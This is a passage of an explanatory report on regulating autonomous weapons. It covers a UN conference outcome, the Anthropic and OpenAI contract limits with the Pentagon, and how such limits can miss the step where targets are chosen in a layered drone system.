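The review conference ended early on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, although the secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. A binding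 protocol is therefore unlikely before late 2028, and until then the existing law of war and national rules such as the American directive will govern plays that use force.

### The companies' limits

AI companies have meanwhile tried to limit military use of their models through contracts. In a February 2026 dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, though he did not rule out such weapons forever. The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military lawfully uses its tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company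 sued.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The clause it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, but the Pentagon is rewriting it. A looser directive would weaken the clause without any change to the contract.

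Anthropic's limit is also open to interpretation. The company reportedly considered human monitoring a sufficient safeguard in its bid for the drone competition, but the directive would still classify drones that chose their own targets under such monitoring as autonomous weapons. The difference did not affect Anthropic's bid, which excluded automated targeting, but it would matter in a contract that relied only on the phrase "fully autonomous."

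A limit on what one company's model may do can also fail to cover the step where targets are chosen. In the brigade's area order, a language model might only translate the commander's words into the name of a play, a box on the map and a two-hour limit. Another company's recognition software would then decide which vehicles were launchers, and a third company's planner would assign drones to them. If the drones struck a truck instead of a launcher, the language model's developer could still truthfully say that its model had selected no targets.
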